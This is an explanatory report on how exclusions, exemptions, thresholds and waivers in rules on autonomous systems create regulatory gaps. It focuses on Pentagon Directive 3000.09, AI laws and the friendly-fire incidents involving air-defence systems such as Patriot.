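# How Exclusions in AI Autonomy Rules Create Regulatory Gaps

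## How scope rules decide which systems are overseen

A scope rule is the part of a law, treaty or policy that sets out which systems, people or uses it covers. Rules on autonomous machines depend heavily on this wording because "autonomous" and "artificial intelligence" have no settled meaning and the technology keeps changing. If the drafters leave a system out, the duties in the rest of the text (testing, approval, reporting) do not apply to it, however dangerous it is. Governments have written scope rules for weapons, cars, warships, pathogens, computer chips and, since 2023, the most capable AI models.

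An early example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The ban plainly covered a warhead on a satellite. The Soviet Union then turned to the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which sent a missile onto an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it had completed one orbit. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why technology rules miss their targets, the system broke no obligation because an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once. Yet it could deliver the same kind of warhead and evade the American early-warning network. The United States had to extend that network, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

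### The parts of a scope rule

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes four things a scope rule has to settle: what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. Most of the trouble with autonomous systems is in defining what the rule regulates, and drafters have five main tools for doing so.

A definition sets what kind of system a rule covers. The central definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A threshold adds a quantity, such as a number of tons, kilometres or computing operations, at which duties begin. An exclusion places something entirely outside the rule. For example, the 2023 version of the directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

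An exemption keeps a system inside the rule but frees it from only one particular duty. Some defensive weapons, for example, are exempt from the directive's senior review, an extra round of approval by top Pentagon officials. A waiver is an official's decision to lift a duty in a particular case. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review for "urgent military need". Outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, which left unclear whether no programme had met the conditions for it or officials had waived it.

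American agencies do not use "waiver" and "exemption" consistently. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" when that permission is only implied. For comparing rules across fields and countries, it is more useful to distinguish them by when the decision is made. An exemption frees a whole class in advance, in a text that anyone can read if the rule is public, while a waiver depends on what an official decides later, perhaps in private.

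### Where drafters cut, and why

A "carve-out" is any exclusion or exemption in a scope rule. Some carve-outs are based on domain, such as cyberspace in the Pentagon's directive and defence in many AI laws. Others are based on speed or defensive purpose, which often go together, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to react. Others exempt systems under human supervision, on the theory that a person who watches or approves the machine's choices supplies the missing judgment. Carve-outs in naval treaties are based on size, and those in the Biological Weapons Convention on intended use. The convention's first article, quoted in *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, exempts agents held for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

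The type of actor matters too. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, have proposed making the company, rather than the model or its use, the trigger for AI regulation.

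Drafters usually defend a carve-out in one of four ways, one of which is to say that another body already regulates the matter. The EU's AI Act leaves out systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records comparable carve-outs across its sample, with a separate legal regime for those fields. This is a good reason when the other body does act, but shared jurisdiction can leave a harm with no regulator. The legal scholar Buzbee describes a "regulatory commons", in which each regulator has an incentive to neglect a problem because many others could take it up.

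Lawmakers may also exclude some systems from a rule to keep existing products legal. In 2011, Nevada's legal definition of a driverless car turned out to cover ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

A third reason is the need for political consent. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that wants to protect a weapon can ask for an exemption in exchange for joining. Domestic bills are also subject to bargaining. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the final text dropped the performance test and added a requirement that a model cost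 more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill.

Thresholds often spare some firms from burdensome compliance to protect innovation, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and they let regulators concentrate on fewer firms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 and raise development costs by as much as 17%. Such costs are a reason to exempt small developers, but they also give every developer a motive to qualify for the exemption.

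### Three routes out of a rule

A system can fall outside a rule because the drafters deliberately excluded it, because its maker redesigned it to fall below the rule's threshold, or because someone relabelled it without changing it. Reversing a deliberate exclusion requires a political decision. Redesign calls for a threshold based on a better measure, and relabelling calls for inspectors who examine the system itself.

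Companies outside AI have long redesigned products to avoid regulation. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, which faced lighter environmental requirements than a passenger car. Yew and colleagues, who collect these cases, call conduct "avoision" when it follows the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. When many manufacturers do this to stay under the same threshold, their designs cluster just below it, a pattern known as bunching.

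Relabelling can take even less work, since nobody has to rebuild anything. Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. But several defendants in American patent cases lost after claiming a similar exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue.

Whether a system counts as autonomous often depends on what a human does. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might add a human "veneer", a reviewer who passes on the machine's advice, and then argue that the product is no longer autonomous enough to be an AI system under the EU AI Act. They had little evidence of firms doing this because the Act was new. The argument may well fail, since the Act's definition covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among a system's outputs. The danger is still real, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice and a nominal reviewer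 may catch very little.

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision to engage. The drones could therefore be autonomous weapons, but they reportedly operate as semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* attributes this to both system design and operating procedure. The classification is more than a label as long as the operator really decides. But where procedure alone keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, a new order can make it autonomous with no change to the machine.

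### Missed dangers and needless burdens

A scope rule will misclassify some systems even if no one games it. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, observe that most regulation works by proxy. Legislators ban driving through a red light because it usually indicates unsafe driving, and they set a minimum voting age because age usually indicates maturity. These proxies are easy to check but sometimes wrong. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose would cover, and over-inclusive when it catches cases that need no regulation.

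This example uses ten hypothetical delivery drones and a rule that requires a safety review for every drone at or above a set weight. A drone is "dangerous" if it is likely to kill someone when it fails.

| Drone | Weight | Dangerous? | Line at 50 kg | Line at 25 kg | Line at 10 kg | Line at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kg | No | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| B | 6 kg | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Reviewed |
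| C | 9 kg | No | Free | Free | Free | Burdened |
| D | 14 kg | No | Free | Free | Burdened | Burdened |
| E | 18 kg | Yes | Missed | Missed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| F | 27 kg | No | Free | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened |
| G | 35 kg | Yes | Missed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| H | 48 kg | No | Free | Burdened | Burdened | Burdened |
| I | 60 kg | Yes | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
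| J | 90 kg | Yes | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| **Dangerous drones missed** | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Harmless drones burdened** | | | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Lowering the limit from 50 kg to 5 kg brings in all three missed drones but puts four harmless ones through an unnecessary review. No weight limit avoids both kinds of mistake. The choice depends on how bad each mistake is, and Schauer and Zeckhauser likewise conclude that the frequency and consequences of false negatives should be weighed against those of false positives. Suppose that missing one dangerous drone does as much harm as burdening *k* harmless ones. The total harm is then 3*k* at 50 kg and 4 at 5 kg, so the lower limit is better once *k* exceeds 4/3. Limits of 25 kg and 10 kg give totals of 2*k* + 2 and *k* + 3. Neither is the least harmful option at any value of *k*, and when *k* is close to 4/3, both are worse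 than either extreme.

Redesigning a drone can change how many dangerous drones a rule misses, even if the rule stays the same. If the threshold is 25 kg and the maker of drone G reduces its weight to 24 kg, the rule misses three dangerous drones instead of two and still burdens two harmless ones.

Adding a second criterion may improve a rule more than choosing a better threshold. Suppose B and E are dangerous because they are the only drones that fly faster than 100 km/h. A rule for drones that weigh 25 kg or more *or* fly faster than 100 km/h covers both, and the only other drones it burdens are F and H. With *and* instead of *or*, the rule would cover no drones. The two versions of SB 1047 differed in the same way. The performance test was an alternative to the computing threshold and widened the bill's reach, while the cost test was an additional condition and could only narrow it.

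Numerical thresholds also go out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit to 85 billion as ordinary computers became faster.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computing used to pre-train a model, the measure that early frontier AI rules relied on, as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. Open standards, such as a ban on "unreasonable" risk, go out of date more slowly and leave less room for designs that fall just under a numerical threshold, but a developer acting in good faith cannot be sure in advance what they require.

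### When an exclusion becomes a gap

A system that one rule excludes may still fall under others. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, whether or not the weapon they use goes through senior review. An exclusion therefore creates a regulatory gap only if the system poses the risk the rule was meant to address and gets no equivalent oversight.

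That test is difficult to apply because it depends on what counts as "equivalent." The law of war binds a commander at the moment of attack, while senior reviewers question a weapon's developers before anyone fields it. The two are not equivalent merely because they concern the same weapon. It helps to compare who does the checking, at what stage, and what power they have to stop the project.

People outside government sometimes cannot complete the comparison, because military and intelligence bodies often govern AI through unpublished instruments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that an instrument missing from the public record cannot be distinguished from one that does not exist. For example, Directive 3000.09 does not cover the CIA, but whether that leaves a gap depends on internal rules that the public may never see.

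Carve-outs can be compared by asking where the drafters drew the line, why they drew it there, which systems fell outside it, what other oversight still applied to those systems, and what happened afterward.

The Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992, is an earlier example of a definition deciding which technologies a law covers. Makers of digital recording equipment owed royalties only if it could copy "digital musical recordings", a term that left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Congress was drafting for digital audio tape, which it expected to become a standard household format. The Act therefore did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its files from a hard drive. Ordinary copyright law still protected the music but did not require royalties on the device. When the record industry sued, the appeals court acknowledged that its reading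 would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but applied the definition as written.

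## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that the military did not intend to attack. The directive is an order to the department's own staff, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

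A weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. Missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

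These definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on how the military intends to use it. A drone that can pick its own targets meets both if the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has picked.

### Exclusions, exemptions and waivers

A weapon can avoid the senior review through an exclusion, an exemption or a waiver, and the amount of oversight that remains is different for each.

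The 2023 list of exclusions covers cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance. It also covers autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which the 2012 list did not. The directive gives no reasons for these exclusions. Some reasons are easy to guess, since an unguided bomb doesn't select targets and a person steers a wire-guided missile. That explanation doesn't work for mines, which can attack long after anyone last touched them. Targeting software may fall under the exclusion for non-weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right.

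An exempt weapon must still allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and it must undergo realistic testing and a legal review. The exemption removes only the senior review, in which three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. The 2023 directive also requires the acquisition office to ensure that officials document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

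Any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. In 2012 the waiver could cover everything in the senior review except the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The waiver clause does not extend to that paragraph or to the section on testing.

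### How the exemptions changed between 2012 and 2023

| Type of weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Exempt; on an uncrewed platform, it must be designed not to choose new targets if communications fail | Exempt if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously |
| Operator-supervised, defending crewed platforms or installations | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks, but may not select humans as targets | Exempt against the same attacks, for materiel targets only; the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
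| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Senior review | Exempt for materiel targets |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets | Exempt | Exempt |

The 2012 rule on lost communications addressed the danger that an enemy could jam the link between a drone and its operator, leaving the drone to act without further instructions. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and each drone could keep adjusting its flight path after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Such a drone could satisfy the 2012 rule because a person had already chosen the target. A drone that searched for a different target after losing the signal would not, and it would have needed senior review.

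The 2023 directive has much the same effect, because a drone that its makers intend to choose new targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so loses the exemption. But the old rule required a design that prevented the behaviour, while the new exemption depends on which modes the makers intended. A drone that selects new targets because of a software fault therefore now falls under the general rules on testing and safe failure. Those rules became a little stricter in 2023. Both versions require a weapon to stop or request more input if it can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version applies the same requirement to the intended geographic area.

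The exemption for defending people widened in 2023. In 2012 it covered weapons on board a crewed platform, such as a gun that protects the ship carrying it. Now the launcher can be on another ship or at a distance from the base it protects. The change in wording from "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets" probably makes little difference. Neither version has a clause on crewed aircraft, which are objects with people inside.

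The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is the largest change, and it is loosely worded. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only when used for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the ship by numbers. The clause on uncrewed vehicles contains neither condition. On the text alone, a drone boat's gun could qualify even if it fired at a single slow enemy drone that an operator had plenty of time to assess. The usual argument for exempting a ship's defensive gun is the need for speed, which can't justify all of this exemption.

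The 2023 definitions replace the 2012 term "human operator" with "operator", but software cannot fill the role because the 2023 glossary still defines an operator as a person.

### Four weapons and the decision steps

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon within its scope needs senior review. Officials first ask whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. If neither is true, they ask whether it defends people, defends uncrewed vehicles or uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, each under the conditions in the table. A weapon that fits none of these categories needs senior review.

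The directive excludes mines at that preliminary step, so none of its requirements apply to them. Yet a naval mine that senses a passing ship and explodes fits the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, since nobody intervenes between activation and attack. Mines must still pass the testing and reviews that, as Garamone reports, the department requires of every weapon. The directive's glossary doesn't define "mine", so a developer could use that label for a device that waits on the seabed and then launches a guided torpedo, although the device might equally be an autonomous weapon that waits a long time before attacking.

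An armed ground robot that shoots at drones attacking it, for example, is a weapon that selects its own targets, so the directive applies and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not. The robot carries no crew and guards no base, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for defending people either. In 2012 it would have needed senior review. Since 2023 it has qualified for the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, provided that an operator can intervene and it fires only at objects. It would still need review if it were also meant to shoot at the soldiers launching the drones or to lead an assault.

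It is harder to predict whether the directive requires senior review for a weapon that can act alone but that the military fields as semi-autonomous, like the Altius drones. The directive requires review for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". But the exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is *intended* to function autonomously, and the flow chart also refers to intended use. The Altius therefore needs review if operators can switch it to an autonomous mode that the military plans to use, but it can probably skip review if the capability is in the software and no one intends to use it.

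The directive does bar combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover without specific approval. An order to let such a drone choose its own targets would therefore break the policy unless the senior officials had approved that use or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review. But if only procedure prevents the drone from choosing its own targets, this safeguard depends on the commander knowing and obeying the rule, possibly during a battle.

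The drone swarm raises the most difficult question, which is what counts as a "specific target group". The 2012 directive used the phrase without defining it. The 2023 glossary defines it as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous because it searches for a kind of target rather than a specific group.

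Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack is semi-autonomous at launch because a person has selected a specific group of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones have tracked each tank since launch, they are arguably still attacking the group the operator selected. If they have to search the area for tanks, they may be choosing targets by type, which would make them autonomous.

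The original selection quickly loses its value as the target moves. A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. During a 30-second missile flight, it covers only 250 metres, and the circle is about 0.2 square kilometres. The missile's crew can be fairly sure that whatever the seeker finds is the tank they chose, but the swarm's operator can't be, and other tanks, including friendly ones, may have entered the area.

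Officials have to classify the swarm before anyone uses it, so its classification depends on how its designers intend it to behave when a formation breaks up. If it returns to the operator for instructions or abandons the attack, it remains semi-autonomous. If it searches for the dispersed tanks as a class, it has an autonomous mode, and no exemption applies because it is attacking with lethal force. A swarm whose software estimates whether each tank belonged to the original formation falls between these cases. The directive sets no limit on the time since selection, the distance travelled or the software's confidence. Just Security adds that if such a search led to an unlawful strike, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

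### Whether the directive restrains anything

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have criticized the directive for using vague terms, letting officials waive its review and binding only the Defense Department. Officials answer that weapons already get plenty of scrutiny and that the directive adds more. Garamone wrote for the Pentagon's news service in 2023 that every weapon goes through extensive testing, reviews and management oversight, and that the directive requires more of autonomous ones.

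The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon. The senior officials could approve even a weapon designed to select and attack people by itself, as long as it complied with the law of war. Just Security says the natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and that it knows of no reports to the contrary. But the directive allows officials to approve such weapons, so this can only be a guess about whether they have.

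The complaint about vague terms is also fair, though the vagueness is deliberate. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads the phrase to mean that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

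Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In a June 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each target. The directive doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets without that approval.

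The objection to waivers is limited, because waived weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. Other parts of the directive also hold exempt and waived weapons to much of what senior officials check before approving a weapon. These weapons must allow for human judgment, stay within the commander's intended time and area, resist tampering and pass realistic tests. The senior review mainly adds reviewers from outside the service that wants the weapon. They can stop it at two points, which is a real restraint only if they are willing to refuse.

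Exempt weapons depend more on ordinary testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office inside the Pentagon, sets the standards for testing weapons in realistic conditions and approves the test plans of major programmes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Such a cut could leave exempt weapons with less oversight even if the directive's exemptions stay unchanged.

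### Public knowledge of reviews and waivers

Nobody outside the government can say how often the senior review has approved, changed or stopped a weapon, and there is no public count of waivers. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

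Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress has tried to learn more by adding reporting requirements to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

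The 2026 act goes further on waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver. Each notice must describe the weapon, explain why the waiver was issued and estimate how long it will last. The duty also applies under "any successor directive", so replacing the current directive would not end it. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

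These notices go to the committees, may include a classified annex, and cover only waivers. The armed robot defending itself against drones needs no waiver, so fielding it would not trigger a notice. If the Pentagon wanted to avoid telling Congress about a weapon, a broad exemption would now work better than a waiver.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy on military AI, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for reliable and controllable AI. The memorandum does not specify any definition, exclusion or exemption to change.

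The order came during a dispute over how freely the military should be allowed to use AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how a quick rewrite would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local people so that the host country would expel American forces or restrict their flights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress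 could usefully codify the human role in decisions to use force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapons record how they select targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Like the directive, the draft relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the features it requires of weapons make the phrase somewhat more specific.

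The House committee's draft would extend the policy to more systems but give the Pentagon more discretion. According to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the department would have to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The current directive excludes many of these systems because they are not weapons. The department would have to set requirements for their approval, testing and human involvement, but it could decide what to require. Both drafts date from the summer of 2026, and the final act may differ from either.

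The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill proposed by U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator. The directive instead uses "select *and* engage". Because of the word "or", the bill's definition would appear to cover a weapon that only identifies targets and waits for a person to choose among them, as well as a homing missile that finishes the attack on its own after an operator has picked the target. Many weapons that the Pentagon now calls semi-autonomous would then count as autonomous.

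The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version is the latest available, and it is unclear whether the scope has changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, although it released both earlier versions. If it did issue one, the 2024 act entitled the defense committees to a briefing within 30 days.

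The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also issued guidance in November to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons that destroy drones. Many such weapons could already skip the senior review under the 2023 exemptions, as long as an operator supervises them and they protect a base, a crew or another drone.

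## Fast defensive weapons that skip senior review

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has exempted operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The US Navy had used one such weapon, the Phalanx gun, since 1980, and the Army had fielded its Patriot missile system in 1984. The exemption therefore kept weapons already in service out of a review meant mainly for new ones.

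### How Phalanx and Patriot work

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars, mounted on a warship as the last defence against missiles. One radar searches for objects. A computer checks each object's speed, whether it is getting closer and whether it could hit the ship, and a second radar tracks those that pass these tests. In automatic mode, the gun then fires up to 75 rounds a second and tracks its own bullets by radar to correct its aim. Phalanx does not check whether an aircraft is friendly. The crew can order it to hold fire, but they exert most of their control beforehand, by choosing the mode and settings.

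The Phalanx gun is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 km of a missile's approach. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying twice as fast covers it in two and a half. An operator who had to study and approve each target would use up most of that time. In May 1987 the American frigate Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

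Patriot covers a much larger area, and identifying targets is harder. According to CSIS's online reference page *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and newer versions can attack aircraft, drones, and cruise and ballistic missiles. Eighteen countries operate Patriot.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defense system for more than 35 years, describes the steps between detection and launch. The radar detects an object and the system classifies it. The crew adds outside information and decides whether the object is hostile and a valid target. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

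One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot was fielded, the Army issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

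The 1991 Gulf War changed that practice. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army left the war confident in that mode. Hawley urged caution in 1992, by his own account without success.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

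The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The units' mission was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

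The board found several causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they drew on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, which made it harder to check with headquarters. Its crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

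After this shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second check before anything fired. On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which he attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor, which destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

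The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

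The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on a chain of failures. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries shared little information with other air defence systems. They also followed a "largely automatic" protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, and the board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

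The board's figures show why that protocol was so poorly suited to Iraq. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, a rate of about 0.005%. But it had only 11 engagements in all, nine of them against missiles, so 18% of its engagements killed friendly aircrew. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. A system can be accurate enough for a saturation attack and still be dangerous when there are very few missiles to intercept. The exemption depends on the kind of attack a weapon is meant to stop, regardless of how many friendly aircraft will be nearby.

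### Iran Air Flight 655

While fighting Iranian gunboats on July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorized the launch after his crew reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, was not choosing targets by itself.

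The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, had misreported the data. The Tornado's crew, by contrast, died because people believed a wrong classification. *Patriot Wars* covers only the Army's system, but *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence weapons, examines both cases, as well as the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

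The shootdown of Iran Air 655 weakens the assumption that a fast weapon is safe if a human decides whether to fire. It doesn't show that an automatic mode would have held fire, since that would have depended on the criteria for firing.

### Whether speed and defence justify the exemption

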